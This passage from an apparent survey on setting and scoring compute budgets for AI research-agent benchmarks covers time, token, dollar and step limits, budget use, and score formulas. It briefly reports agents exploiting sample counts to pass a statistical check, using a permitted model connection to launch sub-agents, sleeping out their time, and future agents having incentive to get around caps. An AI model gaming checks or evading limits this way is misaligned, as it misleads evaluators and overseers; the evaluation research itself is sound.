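A designer can instead limit each training run of the target model. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) has an agent edit the training code of a small language model, train it for exactly five minutes, excluding startup and compilation, and keep the change if the model predicts unseen text better. A larger model, a different batch size and a new optimizer all get the same training time, so the agent can compare them directly. A score that counts training steps, like Prime Intellect's, ignores how long each step takes, so it doesn't penalize an update rule that needs fewer steps but takes longer on each one.

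Karpathy points out that results from different machines are not comparable, because the agent looks for the best model that its own hardware can train in five minutes. That model may be larger on a fast GPU than on a slow one. The time limit also favors changes that help early in training, so an agent will reject a change that would help only after an hour.

The number of runs remains uncapped. Karpathy expects about 12 an hour and 100 overnight, although 12 five-minute runs would leave no time in the hour for startup or thinking. An agent that runs for more nights gets more attempts, and if results are noisy, some of those attempts will look good by luck. Prime Intellect had this problem in earlier tests, when models exploited the number of samples to pass a statistical check. It now requires the average of eight training runs with fixed random seeds to beat a slightly stricter target.

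### Stored and borrowed compute

All these limits can miss computation that happened before the run began. A pretrained model's weights are a form of stored compute because they result from training. An agent limited to one GPU-hour could download, in a minute, a model that took 1,000 GPU-hours to train. Downloaded data can also store compute, for example if a stronger model wrote or filtered the examples. When an agent calls an outside model during the run, the provider's GPUs do the computation, and the agent's own clock records only the time spent waiting.

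In 1GC-7RC, Kampa and colleagues ban pretrained weights, downloads and internet access because they want to test whether agents can build models from scratch. They make one exception, for image segmentation, because training a competitive model from scratch isn't feasible in the 80 minutes allowed. For that task, they give every agent the same two pretrained image models, so all agents have equal access to the compute already spent on pretraining.

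A ban would make less sense in other tests. *ScienceFlow* let its agent download public model checkpoints, as a working engineer might. The tasks of Wiedmann and colleagues test, in large part, how well an agent uses stored compute, because it must judge whether a published specialist model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds, will help and then operate it correctly.

No ban can remove the benefit of the compute used to train the agent's own model, which may also have memorized published solutions. Pinchuk turned off internet access and chose models whose training data ended before the competitions began. Prime Intellect blocked every outside connection except the one to the agent's model, but some agents used that connection to start sub-agents that proposed experiments in parallel. A limit on tokens or dollars could count this extra work, which a wall-clock or step limit would miss.

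### Combining limits

Limiting only one resource leaves too much unconstrained, but several tight limits make it hard to tell which one determined the result. Srikanth and colleagues mostly use one main limit and set the others high enough that runs rarely reach them. On MLE-bench, the main limit is $5, with secondary limits of 500 steps and 24 hours. On a set of programming-contest problems, it is also $5, with secondary limits of 200 steps and 12 hours. When they raised that $5 to $20, they also raised the 12 hours to 36. Under the old time limit, runs might have run out of time before spending $20.

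The choice of unit matters less when one agent is far ahead. Prime Intellect compared each model's best run after equal hours, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three measures, and switching from hours to experiments barely changed the ranking. As with the *ScienceIDE* comparison, these agents had not planned for the shorter budgets. If designers record the resources they don't cap, readers can still make such comparisons.

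For a test against human experts, wall-clock time on fixed hardware is probably the best main limit, because people can work under the same limit. A step limit suits comparisons of search strategies that use the same model, and a dollar limit suits a buyer choosing between models at today's prices. The table lists additional limits for the resources most likely to be substituted for the limited one.

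| Unit | Uncounted input | Likely substitution | Companion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Number and speed of GPUs; parallel model calls | More hardware, faster replies, several jobs at once | Fixed hardware and a token or dollar cap |
| GPU-hours | CPUs; the agent's own model | Work on CPUs; more thinking between runs | Fixed CPU cores and a token cap |
| Tokens | Training of the target model | Long scripted searches with little checking of results | GPU-hour cap |
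| Dollars | Elapsed time; discounts; hardware without a market price | Cheaper models, cached text, slower but cheaper hardware | Dated price list and a wall-clock cap |
| Experiment steps | Thinking; the length of each run | More deliberation; several experiments in one step | Time cap per step and a token cap |
| Time per training run | Number of runs; thinking; startup | More attempts; work moved into startup | Cap on total runs and total hours |
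| Any of these | Pretrained weights, downloaded data, outside models | Reusing or borrowing compute instead of training | List of permitted models and data; restricted internet access |

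## Setting the size of the budget and seeing what agents do with it

The size of a limit can change a finding as much as its unit does. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is METR's comparison of AI agents with human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Testing only at two hours could have led researchers to conclude that AI had overtaken human research engineers.

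The agents, which ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. That gave them an early lead, but people gained more from extra time.

### Splitting a time budget into several attempts

The 32-hour figure is the best score among four experts who each worked for eight hours. Wijk and colleagues scored the agents similarly, using a rule called best-of-k, which keeps the best of k independent attempts. An agent with eight hours can make one eight-hour attempt, four two-hour attempts or sixteen half-hour attempts.

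If each attempt finds a good solution with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5% for a half-hour attempt, the agent has a 19% chance of finding a good solution in two hours, 56% in eight hours and 96% in 32 hours. Short attempts suit an agent with erratic results. Most of the 2024 agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On a problem about speeding up a GPU program, both models found solutions that beat all nine human experts.

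Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt was best. RE-Bench agents could usually see their scores as they worked, but an agent on MLE-bench has to rely on its own estimates. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave the open model GLM 5.2 a budget of 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions. When the model made separate attempts of up to six hours and chose between them by its own estimates, it beat 64% of human entries on average, compared with the 71% it would have beaten if it had always chosen its best attempt.

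A single 24-hour session did better, with the model's chosen submissions beating 69% of human entries. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, ranked higher with separate attempts, although it won more medals in one long session. Restarting therefore seems to help most when a model can't make good use of a long session, as was often true of the models in the original RE-Bench study.

Those models are now two years old, so the eight-hour crossover is weak evidence about current agents. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. Fully automating AI R&D is harder than scoring well on RE-Bench. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on the InnovationEval benchmark that AI cannot yet do this.

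Current models can keep improving their results for days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tracks agents trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours, and 82% after 8.7 days. The length of the test also affects how models rank. After 24 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 3,120 training steps and Opus 4.8 needed 3,180. Opus 4.8 eventually got down to 3,018 and Sonnet 5 to 3,105, though Opus 4.8 had three days and Sonnet 5 only two.

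### What larger budgets add

Small budgets may make many benchmark scores too low. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who worked on RE-Bench and blogs as joelbkr, argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that agents should get "adequate" labor, meaning they can spend tokens until their results level off or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than a person would. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, agents spend at most a few dollars on work that would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

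Becker and colleagues expected the RE-Bench agents to level off as they made more attempts, and there was a slight hint of this between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data, the scores kept rising. This is good evidence about RE-Bench, where an agent can try many ideas that take few resources to test and see which scores best, but weaker evidence about research with no such score. Becker says METR doesn't yet know which tasks stop benefiting from more tokens.

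The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the effect of token limits for a July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with a limit above ten million, and some took 50 million. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, every model's score stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

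A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI found that tasks that take a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80% of cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the estimated trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A small budget can therefore understate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

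More tokens are only one way to use a larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the research paper behind the post, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Letting a model submit repeatedly helped on most benchmarks, but the value of longer runs and parallel attempts varied by benchmark.

FrontierML, a benchmark that the company Induction Labs released in October 2026, is closer to AI research. It gives agents 12 hours on ordinary processors and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data for 21 tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three budget sizes. Its score rose by about three points each time the budget doubled, with no sign of levelling off. But each extra dollar added much less at larger budgets, falling from 0.18 points between $10 and $50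 to 0.04 between $50 and $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only 4.1 points over the whole range, so its gap to Opus 5.5 grew from 19.9 points to 29.2.

On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues varied the time limit from one hour to ten. After one hour, agents averaged about 10% to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The usual ten-hour cap therefore seems to have limited GPT-5.1 Codex Max but not, on average, Opus 4.5.

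An average can hide runs that needed more time, such as the HumanEval run described at the start. Random variation between runs also makes plateaus hard to locate. At the ten-hour limit, Opus 4.5's overall score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. With that much variation and three runs at each of two limits, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a real gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

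A larger budget doesn't always help. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve a small open model and the scaffold it runs in. Each agent had $500 per benchmark to train, run and test that model, while the agent's own model was billed separately. Meng and colleagues then repeated four of the runs with $1,000. With the larger budget, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on two benchmarks, with 7 more successes in 300 attempts on one and 5 more in 267 on the other. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on software engineering but six percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, despite spending almost twice as much there. With one run at each budget, these results don't establish a trend in either direction.

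### How much of the budget agents use

No agent spent its full budget in the four $1,000 runs. Agents also left money unspent in the main RSIGym experiment, where each had $2,500 across five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the original system's score and a perfect score each agent closed, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Research agent | Amount spent | Share of budget | Gap closed |
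|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 21% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that spending doesn't explain the ranking, and DeepSeek's result supports that conclusion. But the two agents that spent most came first and second, and the two that spent least came last. Spending more may have helped, or better agents may have found more experiments worth paying for.

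A cap can affect an agent even if the agent doesn't spend its whole budget. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 used 88% of its budget when it had $500 and 87% when it had $1,000. It may have planned around the amount it was told, although two runs are weak evidence. An agent can also stop with $60 left because its next training run would cost $80. If that run would have raised the score, the cap lowered the score.

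Agents also leave budgets unused on much more open-ended work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model and a separate GPU allowance. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' submissions and rejected both. One agent had used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%, although both could check what was left and their instructions encouraged them to use it.

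One of the two agents had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but settled on one after five. The other declared its paper finished several hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the draft again. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a larger budget would have saved either paper, because the main faults were weak choices of data and experiments.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. By the time it had chosen an approach to test on a larger scale, it had spent most of the money and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

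### Whether agents can keep to a time limit

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests time management separately from research skill. It took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the usual time limits and asked agents to work for a stated period. Each agent did each task three times, with the longest period typically 16 times the shortest. Most of the requested periods were minutes or hours, but a few research tasks had periods of up to 60 hours.

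GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra typically worked 12 times as long, Sol five times and Fable less than twice. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. The requested time affected it much more on open-ended work such as PostTrainBench and PaperBench, where its results imply that it would work about eight times as long if the requested time were 16 times longer.

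An agent can run for its whole time budget without using it well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose logs could be classified, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. An organizer who checked only elapsed time would count all of these runs as having used the full budget.

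Nearly two thirds of tasks got the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and 23% to 25% got a higher one. The remaining one in seven or eight got a lower score, so some of the improvements were probably luck as well. Many of the tasks were questions with a single correct answer, where extra time helps little. On tasks where it does help, stopping early can lower the score substantially. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

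Agents were worse at predicting how long they would need. When no duration was requested, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. The same models could closely estimate how long a finished run had taken if their logs contained timestamps. Without such clues, Sol's typical error rose from 7% to more than a factor of five. These agents seem to have little internal sense of time and infer it from whatever clocks they can find. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that Astra's better control comes from training that rewards following instructions about duration, but they didn't test this.

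Access to a clock can affect research scores too. In the MLE-bench study, Brilliantov and colleagues gave Malena, their single-session agent, a tool that reported the remaining time and the state of the hardware. In one comparison, removing this tool reduced the share of competitions in which Malena won a medal from 62% to 51%, though part of the drop may be due to the missing hardware information. But automatic reminders at four points during the run reduced the medal rate from 59% to 49%, perhaps because they distracted the agent.

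Agents also behave differently depending on the limit they are told. Brilliantov and colleagues ran Malena on DeepSeek V4 Pro with several time limits and almost identical instructions. Its results after the same number of hours differed considerably between limits, which suggests that it adjusted how long it explored before settling on an approach. The first six hours of a 24-hour run are therefore a poor substitute for a six-hour run. This weakens any comparison that uses scores from earlier points in one long run, including the 24-hour figures for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 above.

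### Why agents stop early

One possible explanation for the unspent budgets is that current agents do what the task seems to require and then stop, without trying to use more compute. If so, they would have little reason to exceed a cap, since they already leave some of their compute unused. GPT-6 Sol's behavior in RSIGym fits this explanation, because it ended every run voluntarily and on two benchmarks submitted a system without completing any test of it. Fable's habit of ignoring the requested time on short tasks also fits.

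The other reading is that agents would use more compute if they were better at judging time and money. The open-ended research runs support this. At the original deadline, the agents submitted drafts that still got a weak reject in their own reviews, along with lists of what they would do with more time. They had most of their model budget left and had earlier wasted many hours that they could have spent on some of that work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models trained on human writing underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours.

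Stopping may also have been the right decision sometimes. When Meng and colleagues compared lightly trained target models with more heavily trained ones, or trained models with untrained ones, the version with more training did worse in eight of ten cases. An agent that noticed this pattern would have had good reason to stop spending.

For open-ended research, poor judgment seems the better explanation, because the agents could see that their work fell short and still stopped. But it doesn't fully explain why Astra, which can keep to a requested time quite accurately, used only 54% of its RSIGym budget. The difference may be that in AgentTime it was told to work for the full period, while under a cap it is only allowed to. If so, different instructions could lead it to use more of its budget.

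An agent's unspent budget is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't take extra compute. Caps that today's agents don't reach could start to limit later agents that are better at planning long projects, or agents that a developer tells to keep going. Those agents would then have an incentive to get around the caps, even if the rules hadn't changed.

### Choosing and reporting a budget size

A designer can find out whether a limit is too small by piloting several limits, each two to four times the last, with at least one larger than the limit planned for the final test. The pilot should include the strongest available agents, since they tend to gain the most from extra compute. Each run should have its own announced limit, because of the Malena result, and agents need a reliable way to check how much of their budget is left.

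Such a pilot is affordable for a benchmark like PostTrainBench. Running all 28 jobs with limits of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 hours would take up to 1,050 GPU-hours per agent, or about $2,600 to $3,150 at the prices given earlier, not including the cost of the agent's own model. A sample of seven jobs would cost a quarter as much, and the savings could pay for repeat runs to help distinguish real gains from chance.

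The best budget depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to get successful runs efficiently, AISI recommends looking for the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success. A very small budget produces almost no successes, while a very large one mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. For example, if 2% of runs succeed with one million tokens, 25% with five million and 40% with 20 million, and every run uses its full allowance, then each success takes an average of 50 million, 20 million and 50 million tokens respectively. The five-million-token budget is therefore the most efficient of the three.

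A safety evaluator has good reason to choose a budget of 20 million or more, because the evaluator needs to know what an agent can do if someone is willing to pay for it. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should report the result as a lower bound. Publishing the whole curve of scores against budget lets readers compare agents at the budget that matters to them.

The curve doesn't show why a run ended, so designers should also report the share of the budget each agent used and how many runs reached the limit, stopped voluntarily or crashed. They should separately count runs that sat idle for their last hours. To find out whether an agent gave up too soon, a designer can tell it to continue with its remaining budget. PostTrainBench's maintainers did this with GPT-5.5, prompting it by hand each time it stopped early, and disclosed it on the leaderboard. Disclosure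 matters because scores with and without such prompts aren't comparable.

Telling an agent to continue after it stops can show whether it stopped too early. Checking whether the cap itself holds down the score requires new runs with a larger announced limit. A useful entry in a results table might show that an agent used a median of four hours out of ten, 3 of its 28 runs reached the limit, telling the others to continue added two points, and a 20-hour limit added one more.

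## Turning results and resource use into one score

To rank research agents by a single score, designers have to put results from different tasks, such as loss, runtime and accuracy, on a common scale. If the score includes compute, they also have to decide how many hours or dollars a better result is worth. The scale affects how much each task counts, and the value placed on compute can determine which agent ranks first.

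### Scales that leave compute to the cap

RE-Bench gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a reference solution a score of 1. A raw result x becomes (x − x_start)/(x_ref − x_start), so an agent that beats the reference scores more than 1.

Sometimes the raw result is already a logarithm. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to repair a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) are in the wrong order. Wijk and colleagues record log(loss − 1.5), which is 2.2 for the broken model (loss 10.5) and 0.26 for the official solution (loss 2.8). An agent that reduced the loss to 5 would have closed 71% of the gap in loss between the two but would score only 0.49, because equal reductions in loss earn more credit as the loss falls. Another task uses the log of a script's runtime, so halving the runtime earns the same credit from any starting point.

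RSIGym calculates the share of the gap closed as (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), where s₀ is the original system's score and s is the improved system's. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised the software engineering score from 17.7% to 53.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 51.3% to 85.3%. The raw gains are similar, at 36 and 34 points, but they close 43% and 70% of the gap. Each point gained therefore counts for more on a benchmark where the original system scored higher.

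Rank and colleagues weight each PostTrainBench test by 1/(s_instruct − s_base), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. This works much like RSIGym's formula. On each test, the agent closes some share of the gap between the base and instruct scores, and the overall score is a rescaled average of those shares. For the best agent, that average is (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%. The agent closed 89% of the gap on function calling and between 9% and 61% on the other tests. Function calling therefore accounts for more than a third of the agent's total gain, even though a point on that test has the lowest weight.

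AIRS-Bench, described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), gives agents 24 hours with an H200 GPU. To score a result, it takes −log₁₀ of the result's distance from the best possible score, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy earns as much as going from 0% to 90%. It then scales this value between the worst agent's result and the best published one. One drawback is that a new agent that did worse than all the others would change their scores.

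All these formulas adjust for the difficulty of the task and leave compute to the cap.

### Time to reach a target

A benchmark can instead fix the result and measure how long it takes to reach it. DAWNBench was the first contest with several entrants to do this, according to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018). Entrants trained an image classifier until the right label was among its top five guesses 93% of the time. Training took under 30 minutes at first and later under three minutes. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, adopted the same measure later that year.

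Scoring by time to target rewards speed even when it wastes hardware. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) includes results from the cloud company CoreWeave, which trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The larger run took 64% less time but used 46% more GPU-hours (276 instead of 189).

AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, so it fixes the hardware. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report its latest round, which tested 13 entries on nine training problems using four A100 GPUs. For each problem, they divided the time an entry took to reach the target by the fastest entry's time. They then plotted, for each entry, the share of problems on which this ratio was at most τ, for every τ from 1 to a maximum. The entry's score is the area under this curve, scaled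 so that an entry that is fastest on every problem gets 1.

Suppose there are three problems and the maximum τ is 4. An entry that is fastest on one problem, takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest on another and never reaches the target on the third scores (1 + 0.83 + 0)/3 = 0.61. This score can fall if a faster rival enters, even if the entry's own times stay the same. The time an algorithm spends trying out settings also counts, so an entry can't leave out a long search and report only a short final run.

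The NanoGPT speedrun times only the finished training code and leaves out that search. In this public contest, people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR found that none of the four records credited partly to AI agents came with a figure for the agents' compute use.

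The compute used to find an improvement can be large. In a version of the contest that counts training steps, Prime Intellect reported that its agents needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200-hours to find that improvement.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the contest into 19 tasks for agents. In each task, the agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is (t₁ − t)/(t₁ − t₂), where t₁ is the time of the first record, t₂ is the time of the next, and t is the time of the agent's code. If the records took 200 and 180 seconds and the agent's code takes 190, the agent scores 0.5 because it has recovered half of the speedup. The benchmark limits the agent's search separately, by giving each search method the same number of steps.

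### Targets, noise and hardware

An algorithm that just misses an AlgoPerf target gets no credit for that problem, so the choice of target can change the ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, the Muon optimizer rose from sixth to first. Making all targets easier by the same percentage also affects problems unequally. With targets 10% easier, a standard optimizer took only about 5% of its original time on ad-click prediction, but 75% on language modeling.

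Random variation matters most close to the target, because the loss falls slowly late in training and a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in time. If the loss is falling by 0.001 per second and varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, the time to target has a standard deviation of about two seconds. In May 2026, djdumpling reported a speedrun record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026).

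The contest rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show that the mean loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of 0.01. In the example, four runs would have to average about 3.2777 or less, while 16 could average as much as 3.2788. An entrant who did 16 runs instead of four could therefore stop training about a second earlier in each run.

MLPerf repeats each test, drops the fastest and slowest runs, and averages the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation at roughly ±2.5% for imaging tests, so a 1% lead on those tests could be due to chance.

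A related contest, described in *record submissions*, fixes training at ten minutes on eight H100s and rewards the lowest loss. A new record must improve the loss by at least 0.005, which is easier to check than a speedup of a fraction of a second. Evaluation has its own ten-minute limit, so entrants can't get around the training limit by using unlimited computation during evaluation.

Changes in timing rules or hardware can affect a score as much as a real improvement. When the speedrun's organizers retimed an existing record under updated rules, its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, or almost four seconds. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning the human records on the same hardware as the agents' code. Counting steps instead of time would also remove the effect of hardware, but it favors algorithms with slow steps. Two such algorithms scored slightly better when Kasimbeg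 and colleagues rescored AlgoPerf by step count.

### Ratios, prices and frontiers

The simplest way to include compute is to divide the score by it. On RSIGym, dividing by dollars spent would rank GPT-6 Sol first, although it came last overall. It closed only 21% of the gap but spent $162, which works out to 12.9 percentage points per $100, compared with 4.0 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Claude Opus 5, the overall leader. Dividing by hours instead would put GPT-6 Astra first.

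Subtracting points for each dollar spent gives another ranking, which depends on the size of the penalty. Opus 5 stays in first place if the penalty is below 5.7 points per $1,000. DeepSeek leads between 5.7 and 24 points, and GPT-6 Sol leads above 24.

Maximizing the ratio of reward to resource use is closely related to subtracting a penalty for resource use from the reward. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) trains agents to maximize reward per unit of time by scoring each action as r − ρδ, where r is the reward, δ is the time the action took and ρ is an estimate of the reward rate. If ρ is the highest rate possible, the actions that do best on this score also maximize r/δ. Dinkelbach iteration finds that rate by choosing the best action at the current ρ, setting ρ to that action's own rate, and repeating.

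A ratio therefore weights resource use according to the available results instead of the designer's judgment. This makes sense for an agent that does many tasks in a row, because it can use the time it saves on one task for the next. An agent working on a single research problem may have no such use for saved time.

A Pareto frontier compares agents without assigning a relative weight to score and resource use. It contains every agent that no other agent beats on both. On RSIGym, the frontier for score and spending consists of Opus 5, DeepSeek, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Astra is missing because DeepSeek scored higher and spent less. Measuring elapsed time instead of spending adds Astra to the frontier and removes DeepSeek. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) also identifies different systems as the efficient choice on each measure, with Qwen3.7-Max for cost and OpenClaw for time.

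A frontier can also combine score, time and cost, as *cua-speedrun* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer. But each added resource makes it easier for an agent to be on the frontier. For example, all six RSIGym agents are on the joint frontier for score, spending and time.

A designer can also average scores over a range of budgets, which gives the area under the score–budget curve. *Matching Matters* (Chi, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a run's score at every budget that covers its cost and zero at smaller budgets. A run that scores 0.8 and costs $3 gets 0 at budgets of $1 and $2 and 0.8 at $4 and $8, for an average of 0.4.

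Their overall score is [αQ + (1 − α)A] × (1 − F), where Q is average quality regardless of cost, A is the average over budgets, F is the share of runs that cost a lot and achieved nothing, and α is a fixed weight. They calculate it separately for easy, medium and hard tasks and average the three results. Among 28 pairings of a model with a command-line tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Codex tied for the most tasks passed, with 18 out of 30, but scored only 0.273 overall because it was expensive and 30% of its runs were costly failures. Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi's tool passed 16 tasks and had the highest overall score, 0.525.

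This method is cheap because it needs only one run per task. But it can score an agent zero at a $2 limit even though the agent might have produced a worse but useful result for $2 if it had been told about the limit. The MLE-bench experiments with different announced time limits suggest that agents do adapt in this way.

### Two agents under each formula

Suppose agent A scores 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 with announced limits of 2, 8 and 32 hours, and agent B scores 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80 under the same limits. Suppose also that each score rises linearly with the logarithm of time between these points.

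| Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 2 hours | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Score at 8 hours | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Score at 32 hours | 0.55 | 0.80 | B |
| Hours to reach 0.45 | 4 | 8 | A |
| Hours to reach 0.55 | 32 | 11.9 | B |
| Best score per hour | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Best score minus 0.01 per hour | 0.42 | 0.48 | B |
| Best score minus 0.02 per hour | 0.36 | 0.29 | A |
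| Mean of the three scores | 0.483 | 0.483 | Tie |
| Average over the curve, log time | 0.488 | 0.475 | A |
| Average over the curve, ordinary time | 0.52 | 0.60 | B |

The curves cross at about ten hours, where both agents score 0.51. A reaches any lower target score sooner, while B is faster to any higher one. Using RE-Bench's scale or RSIGym's share of the gap would not change which agent leads at any of the three limits, because on a single task both methods only stretch or shift the scores.

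The two averages over the curve differ because they weight time differently. On a linear scale, 24 of the 30 hours between the shortest and longest limits fall after the eighth hour, and B leads for most of them. On a log scale, the increase from 2 to 8 hours counts as much as the increase from 8 to 32. A and B tie on the plain mean of the three scores, so adding a fourth limit would break the tie. A one-hour limit would probably favor A, and a 128-hour limit would probably favor B.

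With a fixed penalty per GPU-hour, A leads when the penalty is above 0.0125 points and B leads when it is below. Suppose a full point is worth $150 and a GPU-hour costs $3. The penalty is then 0.02 points per hour, and A leads. If the rental price falls to $1.50, the penalty falls to 0.01 and B leads, although neither agent has changed.

*Beyond Final Scores* warns that estimated costs can also shift when providers change how they count tokens or run their models. Over longer periods, the effects of cheaper computing and better training methods are hard to separate. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimated that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, a roughly 600-fold drop. The price per chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. The number of chip-hours fell by a factor of about 220, through some mixture of faster chips and better training methods.

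### A log-ratio score with cost kept separate

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, November 2026) proposed scoring quality alone and reporting cost beside it. The paper's main concern was pass/fail scoring, which gives no extra credit for beating the threshold by a wide margin. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups by contest score, but all ten tie if the test is only whether a model beats the median human. Pass/fail scoring also leaves little room to rank later models on RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues), where Claude Opus 4.6 passes about 97% of the time.

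The proposed score for each task is

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base)/log(J_ref/J_base))).

G is 1 if the submission passes a validity check and 0 if it doesn't. J is the quantity of interest, such as speed, and J_base and J_ref are its values for a baseline and a strong reference solution. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 50, a program that takes 25 seconds scores 2, and one that takes 12.5 seconds or less scores 3. Apart from the validity check and the limits at 0 and 3, this is log runtime on RE-Bench's scale.

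Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it has to be a function f of the ratio x = J/J_base. Successive improvements should earn the sum of their separate scores, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of log x.

The upper limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is useful. In a benchmark of code speedups, one task had an expert solution only 0.1% faster than the baseline. Without a limit, even a modest speedup on that task would earn a very large score, and the task would account for a third of the benchmark's total score. The lower limit is harder to defend for research agents, because an agent that makes a system worse gets the same zero as one that leaves it alone. RSIGym's formula gives a negative score to an agent that makes the system worse.

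The baseline and reference are fixed and dated so that later versions can use the same scale. For runtimes, organizers rerun both solutions on the machine that tests the agents and use only the ratios. The proposal doesn't improve every benchmark. On MLE-bench, the new score (in a linear version for Kaggle results) separates the ten best models into three groups, while medals separate them into four.

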